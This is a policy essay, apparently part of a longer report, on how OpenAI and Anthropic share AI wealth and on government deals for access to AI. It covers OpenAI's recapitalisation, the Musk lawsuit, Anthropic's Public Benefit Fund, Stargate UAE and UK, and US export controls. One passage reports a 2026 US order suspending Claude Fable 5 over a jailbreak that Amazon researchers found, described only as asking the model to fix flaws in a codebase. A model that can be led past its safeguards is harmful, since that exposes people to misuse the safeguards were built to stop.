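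Until then the nonprofit had little money. After creating OpenAI LP, it moved all its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the company. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and in 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. For six years, humanity's share of OpenAI consisted of the nonprofit's control over the company and its claim on profits that might never come.

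### Removing the limit

In February 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Altman told Microsoft about plans to restructure OpenAI. One objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI wanted to convert into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under the first version of that plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

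In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and academics called Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to intervene. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but confirmed that it would remove the limit on profits. It said the limit "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world of many great AGI companies.

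This is a strange reason to drop a promise about dominance. If no company ever becomes dominant, few investors will reach a limit of 100 times their investment, so keeping it costs them little. The limit matters if one company does become dominant, which OpenAI now considered less likely. OpenAI had a better argument, which is that investors pay for the small chance of an enormous return, and without that chance they will invest less or demand more of the company. Investors in its 2025 funding round could hold back part of their money if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year, so keeping the promise had become expensive long before any windfall existed.

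Not For Private Gain (2025) replied later in May that the nonprofit's formal control might mean little. The directors of a public benefit corporation need only balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A director chosen by the nonprofit would have the same duty as one chosen by investors, and if the nonprofit fired directors for favouring profit, their replacements might feel obliged to make the same choice. Only large shareholders can sue over the public purpose, and the group knew of no reported case in which any had. It also pointed out that OpenAI was giving up its commitment that the nonprofit would own AGI once it was developed. It described the loss of this commitment and of the profit cap as a transfer of potentially extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors.

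In its own letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) presented the plan as the latest step in almost a decade of adapting its structure to its mission. The nonprofit, which had control but almost no money under the old structure, would control the new company, own a large part of it, and have "expanded resources" to spend.

The attorneys general let the recapitalisation go ahead in October 2025. Jennings published her conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

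- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company keeps the nonprofit's mission and uses the Charter's principles to carry it out.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.
- The nonprofit gets access to the company's research, models and staff.
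- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of major changes in governance.

Not For Private Gain had asked for the mission to come first in every decision. Jennings got that only for decisions about safety and security. Directors may also weigh shareholders' interests when they decide what to charge in poor countries or how much computing power to reserve for people who cannot pay. None of her published conditions sets an amount that the Foundation or the company must give away.

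The condition about two separate directors also shows how much the negotiating parties overlapped. The nonprofit held the claim to profits above the limit and the company's investors wanted that claim removed, but largely the same people sat on both boards. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to check that the nonprofit got a fair deal, which was the closest the beneficiaries came to having separate representation in the negotiation. She represents them under Delaware law, and her office describes them as "all of humanity", but only the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her.

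The attorney general is a stronger enforcer than any in the British memorandum, because a company cannot ignore her as easily as it could a foreign minister. It is less clear that she would remain one if OpenAI became dominant. Delaware depends heavily on taxes and fees from companies incorporated there, and those companies can leave. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. A charity would find it harder to leave, since its assets stay subject to supervision, but a very rich company would still have a lot to offer the state or threaten it with.

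### What the nonprofit gave up

The Foundation received a 26 per cent stake in the company. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion for the company. The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI promised that this additional equity would be "significant", but did not announce the number of shares.

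How good a deal this was depends on OpenAI's eventual value. Suppose that in late 2040 it is worth either $5 trillion or $20 trillion, that its owners can divide that value immediately, and that it has issued no new shares since 2025. The warrant then pays nothing at $5 trillion, which is exactly ten times the starting value. The old limit is less certain, so the table uses both the $250 billion from the testimony and a guess of $2 trillion. The guess is higher because Microsoft's rights alone would have grown to more than $1.1 trillion by then. The warrant's size is unknown, so the last row assumes that it doubles the Foundation's stake.

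| What the nonprofit would receive | OpenAI worth $5 trillion | OpenAI worth $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms, investors' limit of $250 billion | $4.75 trillion | $19.75 trillion |
| Old terms, investors' limit of $2 trillion | $3 trillion | $18 trillion |
| New terms, 26% stake only | $1.3 trillion | $5.2 trillion |
| New terms, if the warrant doubles the stake | $1.3 trillion | $10.4 trillion |

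At these values the critics are right, because the nonprofit would lose trillions of dollars. Even a very large warrant would recover less than half of the loss in the case where OpenAI is worth most. But the new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is only moderately successful. With a limit of $2 trillion, the 26 per cent stake is worth more than the old claim as long as the company is worth less than about $2.7 trillion. With a limit of $250 billion, that threshold falls to about $340 billion, and investors already valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026.

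The Foundation also no longer has to wait for investors to take their full share before it gets anything. It can in principle sell shares and spend the money today. Someone who thinks that a dominant OpenAI making trillions would have found a way around the profit cap should therefore prefer the 26 per cent stake.

In February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new capital in a deal that valued the company at $730 billion before the investment, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). If the Foundation bought none of the new shares and had no protection against dilution, that round alone cut its stake from 26 per cent to about 22.6 per cent. The round also raised the company value needed to trigger the warrant to more than about $5.75 trillion, because the trigger is a share price and there are now about 15 per cent more shares.

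### What the Foundation has given away

By the end of 2025 the Foundation was the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes figures from its tax filing, which the New York Times obtained. The Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be about $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity.

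The comparison is harsh on the first year, since the Foundation had owned its shares for only two months and could not easily sell them. It had started 2025 with about $14 million. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, with no time frame, to health and to what it calls AI resilience, which means preparing society for AI's risks. In March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion within a year, and in May it set aside $250 million for workers and economies that AI disrupts. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

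That is a real increase, but from a very low base. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend, and no one outside the Foundation can insist on a faster pace or a share of the money. The Foundation chooses its causes and recipients. Most of the 2025 money, $40.5 million according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), went to 208 nonprofits under a programme for community organisations that OpenAI had opened only to American charities. Research on Alzheimer's disease, a planned priority, could help patients everywhere, but the Kenyan or Canadian government would have to apply like any other applicant for money to retrain its workers.

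### Musk v. OpenAI

The only serious attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promise in court came from Musk, a co-founder who later started a competing AI company, xAI. He had donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for a particular charitable purpose, and that OpenAI had betrayed that purpose by becoming a commercial business.

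Before a court could decide whether this was true, Musk had to show that he had standing to sue. He asked California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). His own standing depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion if they had, but that otherwise he could not challenge it (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 she ruled that a donor can enforce a charitable trust and sent the case to trial.

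Her ruling also explains who else can sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, but not to the general public, because it wanted to protect charities from harassment. The modern American summary of trust law adds the donor. If the intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, they are not among those who can sue.

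The evidence shows that private conviction can be a weak guarantee. In the autumn of 2017, OpenAI's leaders assured Musk that they wanted to remain a nonprofit. In November, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with social aims). Days later he wrote that perhaps they should switch to a for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk's donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it. According to the ruling, he had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified at the trial, said the for-profit had generated about $200 billion for the nonprofit.

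In May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to choose between these accounts. Its verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had wanted OpenAI to return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He announced an appeal and complained, correctly, that the court had never ruled on the merits.

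The deadline for a claim of breach of charitable trust was three years, and the jury found that Musk had known enough to sue by 2021, so his claim was too late. A similar time limit would protect the Windfall Clause from shareholder suits, but here it protected the company. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in steps over several years, and a donor who waited to see the outcome lost the right to sue over the early steps. Few people had donated enough to sue, and fewer could afford a trial against one of the world's most valuable companies. The remaining potential challengers are the two attorneys general, who have both accepted the new structure.

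### The stock market

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and expects to list in 2027. Altman says the Foundation will keep governing the company and that the mission will take priority if it conflicts with returns. When asked in September what happens if the share price drops, he answered, "Then it falls" (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He also said that OpenAI was willing to grow its revenue more slowly than it could.

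In December Brockman told employees in a memo that revenue would be OpenAI's most important business metric, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He said that the free version of ChatGPT would stay and that revenue helps pay for cheaper and more widely available AI. But he also told staff that if the same spending would win more users in one region but bring in more expected revenue in another, they should favour the second region, all else being equal. This rule is sensible for a business, but it puts people in poorer countries second whenever user growth and revenue conflict.

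OpenAI is under financial pressure to give more weight to the next few quarters than to what the world may think of it in 2040. Its annualised revenue stayed at around $50 billion from September to November, about 20 per cent below its internal target. According to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), it is on course to burn $45 billion this year, and had raised $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

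Listing OpenAI on a stock exchange would let more people sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, shareholders need at least 2 per cent of the stock to bring such a case. Once the company is listed, Delaware law also accepts shareholders who together own $2 million worth. A foreign government or a charity could easily buy that much OpenAI stock. It would then have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to balance the two interests, and the law protects directors whose decisions are informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve them.

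## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and founders' pledges

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. On 18 November 2026 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. A month earlier it had announced that 5 per cent of its shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's seven founders had already pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own shares, and the company matches shares that its employees donate. Anthropic says these commitments together cover roughly 20 per cent of the company. The founders' pledges make up about 8 of those 20 percentage points and can be withdrawn by the founders at any time.

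### What Anthropic has set aside and what it has only promised

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has contributed the Fund's first 846.8 million shares. On 30 June that was 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares on a fully diluted basis, which counts the shares that would exist if everyone with a right to new ones used it. Anthropic has issued more shares since. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so the Fund now holds about 4.7 per cent.

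Anthropic's board can choose to give the Fund another 2 per cent of the company whenever Anthropic's value rises by 50 per cent, but it is not obliged to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Some accounts of the plan say simply that the Fund gets these extra shares. The value from which the rises are measured is also uncertain. TechCrunch reported that it is the $83 offer price, which would put the next milestone near $124.50 a share, where 2 per cent of the company would be worth about $45 billion. By late November Anthropic had said only that it would publish more about the milestones in the coming months.

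The definition of a step matters most if Anthropic becomes very large. Suppose its value rises tenfold, to $15 trillion, the board makes every grant, and nothing dilutes the Fund. If each step is 50 per cent above the previous one, Anthropic passes five steps and the Fund ends up with about 15 per cent of the company. If each step is half of the starting value, Anthropic passes 18 steps and the Fund ends up with about 41 per cent.

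The employees' scheme comes closest to a contractual trigger. About half of the staff take part. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee, and it filed the plan documents with its prospectus. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Most of these employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants over time. Donors cannot take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for the charity to spend it.

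Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. The pledged shares were worth about $112 billion at the offer price, more than the Fund's stake. Lock-up rules keep the founders from selling most of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

| Commitment | Value at the $83 offer price | Status in late November 2026 |
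|---|---|---|
| Fund's first stake | $70 billion | Transferred to a company that Anthropic owns |
| Further 2% grants to the Fund | Nothing yet | At the board's discretion |
| Employees' pledges and Anthropic's match | about $66 billion | Ratios set in plan documents; most shares still locked up |
| Founders' pledges | about $112 billion | Revocable, with no date or recipient |

Anthropic's share structure makes it easier for the founders to keep their word. They jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder can stay in the LLC while keeping only 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they held at the offering, so they could give away 98 per cent of their stake, well over the promised 80, without losing their say (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).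 Many founders of other companies have held on to stock because they would have lost control by selling it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given a reason to expect the gifts. In a January essay he wrote that the thing to fear was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, thinks this fear may make AI donors quicker to give than earlier ones. But he says few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. The pledge depends almost entirely on R, the value the promiser places on keeping its word, and an heir to the shares would not have made the promise.

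### Who controls the Fund

The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity that appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic has announced no comparable arrangement for its Fund and has not yet said who will run it.

This makes the transfer weaker than it looks. Anthropic would pay any dividend on the Fund's shares to a company it owns. Under American accounting rules, shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent do not count as outstanding. The public gains only when the Fund gives away shares or the proceeds from selling them. The board could presumably close the Fund and cancel its stake, unless rules Anthropic has yet to publish prevent it. Every other share's claim on profits would then grow by about 5 per cent, so most people with standing to sue over the cancellation would gain from it.

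Anthropic has described the Fund's purposes broadly. In its announcement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, it mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and gives AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches". Anthropic also says that the Fund's shares will not go toward lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. It has not named recipients or set a timetable for payments.

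The Fund is free to spend abroad. Call-centre workers in Kenya who lost their jobs to AI could be one of the "specific populations", but they would have no claim if the Fund chose Californian workers instead. The British and Korean governments would have no claim either. Early this November Anthropic committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic said this money did not come from the Fund, so it is weak evidence of where the Fund's money will go. The philosopher Peter Singer calls the new AI wealth a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. He may be right, but the donors will decide whether to use it that way.

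Spending the money will also take time. Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so the Fund can raise cash only by selling shares. It holds nearly as many shares as Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the largest stock-market offering on record, and selling them quickly would push the price down. The price is already volatile, and the Fund's stake fell from about $94 billion when trading opened on 19 November to $74 billion at the close on 23 November.

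### What the Trust and public benefit status add

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its directors must also weigh the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This status gives legal protection to directors who want to be generous. A shareholder would find it hard to win a case against the board for giving the Fund another $45 billion in stock. But the status does little to make reluctant directors give, because it sets no amount.

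Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the purpose of public benefit corporations to the Associated Press using Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors had to accept, even if they believed he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation can weigh considerations other than price. But the company has wide discretion over how to measure public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes if the benefit "becomes costly". She also doubted that people in Silicon Valley, convinced that their work is good for humanity, would ask the right questions about it.

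The founders knew that public benefit status would not be enough, because shareholders can elect and remove directors and so tend to get their way. They set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the Trust generally has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

In practice the Trust's majority is less secure. The Trust alone chooses three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders have 50.1 per cent of that vote. The Trust nominates the seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote. However, the board's nominating committee must approve that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. Gadinis concluded that the Trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission. It cannot make everyday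 decisions, and it may be unable to remove most of the directors if it disagrees with them.

Mowshowitz (2026) also finds, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders largely to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. If fewer than three remain in the Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, their special share lapses after a 450-day transition (International Business Times Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust would then run the company. A promise that depends on the founders' goodwill may therefore be better protected after they leave, provided the shares are still in the Fund by then.

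Anthropic responds that the arrangement protects its mission from people who care mainly about the share price. It calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and warns investors that some decisions may conflict with their financial interests. This is a serious defence, because public shareholders can't vote the founders out for giving too much, which is how markets usually discipline generous managers. Gadinis also expects the listing to help, since a public company must disclose more and will want to answer investors' questions.

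The Trust has no announced role in the Fund's spending, but it elects three of the directors, who decide whether to make each 2 per cent grant. Those three have the least reason to refuse, because a grant would dilute the founders and investors but cost the trustees nothing. They would still need a fourth vote to approve one.

### Five per cent of the shares against the windfall brackets

A shareholder's claim on profits starts with the first dollar, while the Windfall Clause leaves the lowest bracket untouched. Treat the Fund for a moment as an ordinary outside shareholder with exactly 5 per cent, ignore any later grants, and let x be Anthropic's annual profit as a percentage of GWP. The Fund's part of that profit is 0.05x. For profits between 1 and 10 per cent of GWP, the clause would take 1 per cent of the slice from 0.1 to 1, and 20 per cent of everything above 1:

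0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2(x − 1) = 0.2x − 0.191

The two are equal when 0.15x = 0.191, which gives x ≈ 1.27. In 2024 that would have meant an annual profit of about $1.41 trillion.

| Annual profit at 2024 GWP | The Fund's 5 per cent | Owed under the windfall brackets |
|---|---|---|
| $111 billion (0.1% of GWP) | $5.6 billion | nothing |
| $1.11 trillion (1%) | $56 billion | $10 billion |
| $1.41 trillion (1.27%) | $71 billion | $71 billion |
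| $2.22 trillion (2%) | $111 billion | $232 billion |
| $11.1 trillion (10%) | $555 billion | $2.0 trillion |

This crossing point is slightly too high, because the brackets apply to profit before tax and shareholders own only what is left after it. With the American federal tax rate of 21 per cent and the Fund's current 4.7 per cent, the crossing point falls to about 1.2 per cent of GWP. Either way, the Fund would give the public more as long as Anthropic is only one of the world's most profitable companies, and the clause would give much more if Anthropic came to dominate the world economy.

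The Fund also has something to spend now. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion and its operating margin in the latest quarter was minus 3 per cent, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic would therefore owe nothing under a Windfall Clause this year, but the Fund's shares are worth about $74 billion because investors expect profits later. Anthropic could also avoid the clause by spending all its revenue on the next model, but if that made the company more valuable, the Fund's shares would rise. New share issues are a bigger worry, because Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and may need to sell more stock to pay for them. Selling it at a fair price would not immediately reduce the value of the Fund's shares, but it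 would shrink the Fund's part of any later windfall.

The Fund does better than a promise to pay later on two of the five questions, "how much?" and "who decides that the moment has come?" The amount is a fixed number of shares, and for the first stake there is no future event left to argue about. The Fund does worse than the Windfall Clause on who is owed and who can enforce, because the clause at least creates a distributor that can sue the company. If Anthropic became dominant, the shares would keep their value and probably gain a great deal, but they would still belong to Anthropic.

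Anthropic could fix much of this by moving the shares to a separate trust, with independent trustees and beneficiaries who have a right to sue. That would cost it little beyond what it has already said it will give away, and the rules it plans to publish are an obvious place to set up the trust. A government that wants its citizens among the beneficiaries should ask before those rules are published.

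## OpenAI for Countries and other deals for access to AI

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Fund may eventually send money abroad, but neither gives a foreign government any right to use the companies' models. Several governments have tried to secure access separately, by offering land, electricity and capital. These deals should be easier to enforce than gifts because each side has something the other wants, but the host may have less to bargain with once the data centre is running.

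### What OpenAI offers and what it asks for

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its project with Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI (2025) offered to help each partner country build data centres on its own territory, to adapt ChatGPT to the country's language and public services, and to start a national fund for new companies with both local money and its own. In return, the partner would invest in Stargate sites elsewhere. In practice, the partner also has to find a site and a lot of electricity. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

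OpenAI also said it would coordinate with the US government, and that partners' investments would support "continued US-led AI leadership". A host country that signs with OpenAI therefore also depends on the US government, which may not have promised it anything.

The programme's stated aim was to spread "democratic AI", which OpenAI defined partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The UAE's capital, energy and empty land seem to have mattered more than its politics. A country with little to offer would have to rely on the UN's capacity-building programmes, which offer help with skills, data and infrastructure.

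### The UAE

During Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled a plan for a campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would help run it. The UAE would guard against diversion of the technology and work with the United States to tighten checks on customers. The computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies), so the UAE could not freely choose who used the campus.

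OpenAI's part is a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to Converge Digest. OpenAI also said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". People in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave no price or level of service, so it is hard to see what this added.

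The UAE gave much more. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If the US government later withheld the chips, the Emirati money would already be in the United States, and rebuilding ties with Chinese suppliers would take time.

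No part of Stargate UAE was running by 23 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), which projects 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old by then, so its projection rests partly on how fast similar buildings went up. More recent reporting broadly agrees with the projection. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the 200-megawatt phase as almost finished and quoted an executive who said work had never stopped.

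The war with Iran has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Four of Reuters' sources said that the UAE would now probably spread the remaining capacity across several sites, and officials were considering putting some underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, Zanon (2026) judges that everything beyond the first phase is still only planned. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

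### The UK

OpenAI's paused British project was far smaller. For a rough comparison, IBTimes UK reported that a planned Microsoft supercomputer in Essex would have drawn 50 megawatts for 23,040 Nvidia chips, which works out to about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, OpenAI's first 8,000 chips would have needed about 17 megawatts, less than a tenth of the UAE's first phase, and 31,000 chips about 67 megawatts.

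The British project was meant to secure control over data. OpenAI wanted its models to run on British computing power for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security. This would have kept patient records or defence documents in the country, but OpenAI or the US government could still have withdrawn the model.

Microsoft, like OpenAI, has retreated, terminating its contract for the Essex site. Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale, the developer of both projects, not to expect electricity there until the 2030s. Google has reportedly agreed to take capacity at another Nscale site in west London. British data centres can therefore find other customers, but this gives the British government no claim on any company's models.

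| | Stargate UAE | Stargate UK |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts in 2026 | 8,000 chips, perhaps rising to 31,000 |
| Status in late 2026 | First phase nearly finished; later sites under review | Paused since April |
| Owner of the chips | Probably G42 | Nscale, if the project had gone ahead |
| Control of model weights | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| American licence for the chips | Required | Not required under the rules left in place in May 2025 |
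| Published terms | Announcements, but not the contract | Announcements and a non-binding memorandum |

The entries on ownership and weights are partly inferred. Epoch AI calls G42 the "likely" owner, and Nscale would have been selling capacity to OpenAI. None of the announcements includes transferring weights to the host, so OpenAI presumably keeps control of them even when they are stored on a server in Abu Dhabi.

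### American policy since January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended export licensing of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It largely exempted 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Norway and Canada. Most other countries, including the UAE, were each limited to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent through 2027, though companies with special approval could exceed that limit. The rule also required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad.

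On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying that it burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The administration unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus the same week. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, five times the old ceiling. The full cluster would have forty times the computing power that the ceiling allowed.

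The UAE still needs licences under the older rules. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Epoch AI interprets reports of the wider agreement to mean that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of the best chips a year. The US government can slow or stop the project by delaying the next licence, without breaking any promise.

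In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of US companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and federal lenders can help finance them. The packages must comply with export controls, so the programme makes it easier to buy American AI but does not guarantee continued supply.

Britain signed a government-to-government version with the United States that September. Under its terms, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments would promote exports offering "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". By December, according to press reports at the time, American officials had suspended work on the agreement because of unrelated trade disputes, including one over food standards. An ally can therefore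 lose the benefits of an AI agreement even if it has kept to the terms.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

The sharpest change came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a US government order that cut off its fifteen partner countries. The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

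The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the method had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The letter did not detail the government's concern, so outsiders have mostly had Anthropic's side of the argument.

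Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model and ensure its "alignment" with American interests, as Enterprise AI World and Fortune (2026) report. No statute required Anthropic to get approval before selling Fable abroad. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, but wants its use to follow a transparent process set out in law.

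Britain was nearly exempt from the chip rules in January 2025, but in June 2026 the next administration barred it from using a commercial American model. Britain had done nothing to cause the change, and its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allies.

Other restricted releases have followed the same pattern. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Axios reported that in September OpenAI itself restricted the full cyber capabilities of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers. A foreign cyber-defence agency that wants the full version has to ask for it, and no published rule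 entitles it to access.

### Trading data centres for access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about AI and middle powers, thinks these countries should bargain for a right of access to American AI models. A week after the Fable order, he proposed that they build data centres quickly and offer the capacity to American AI companies, which need it to serve their customers. In return, he said, they should demand that any model on sale in the United States also be on sale in their country.

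He would make the deal with the companies and leave out the US government, since it might drop a technology agreement over an unrelated dispute, as it apparently did with its agreement with Britain. A company with billions of dollars invested in Norwegian or Korean data centres would also have a reason to lobby the US government whenever it threatened to cut those countries off.

A parity clause would have done little for Britain in June. Anthropic had switched Fable off for Americans too, so for most of the 18 days equal access would have meant no access. The clause would have started to matter in late June, when, GovConWire reports, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. But Anthropic could then have replied that American law forbade it to serve anyone else, which is a commonly accepted excuse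 under contracts.

A better contract would settle in advance who bears that loss. For example, the company might have to keep paying for the data centre while its model was unavailable, or let the host rent the capacity to someone else. The second remedy would be harder to apply in Abu Dhabi, where the US government has a say in which cloud providers may use the chips.

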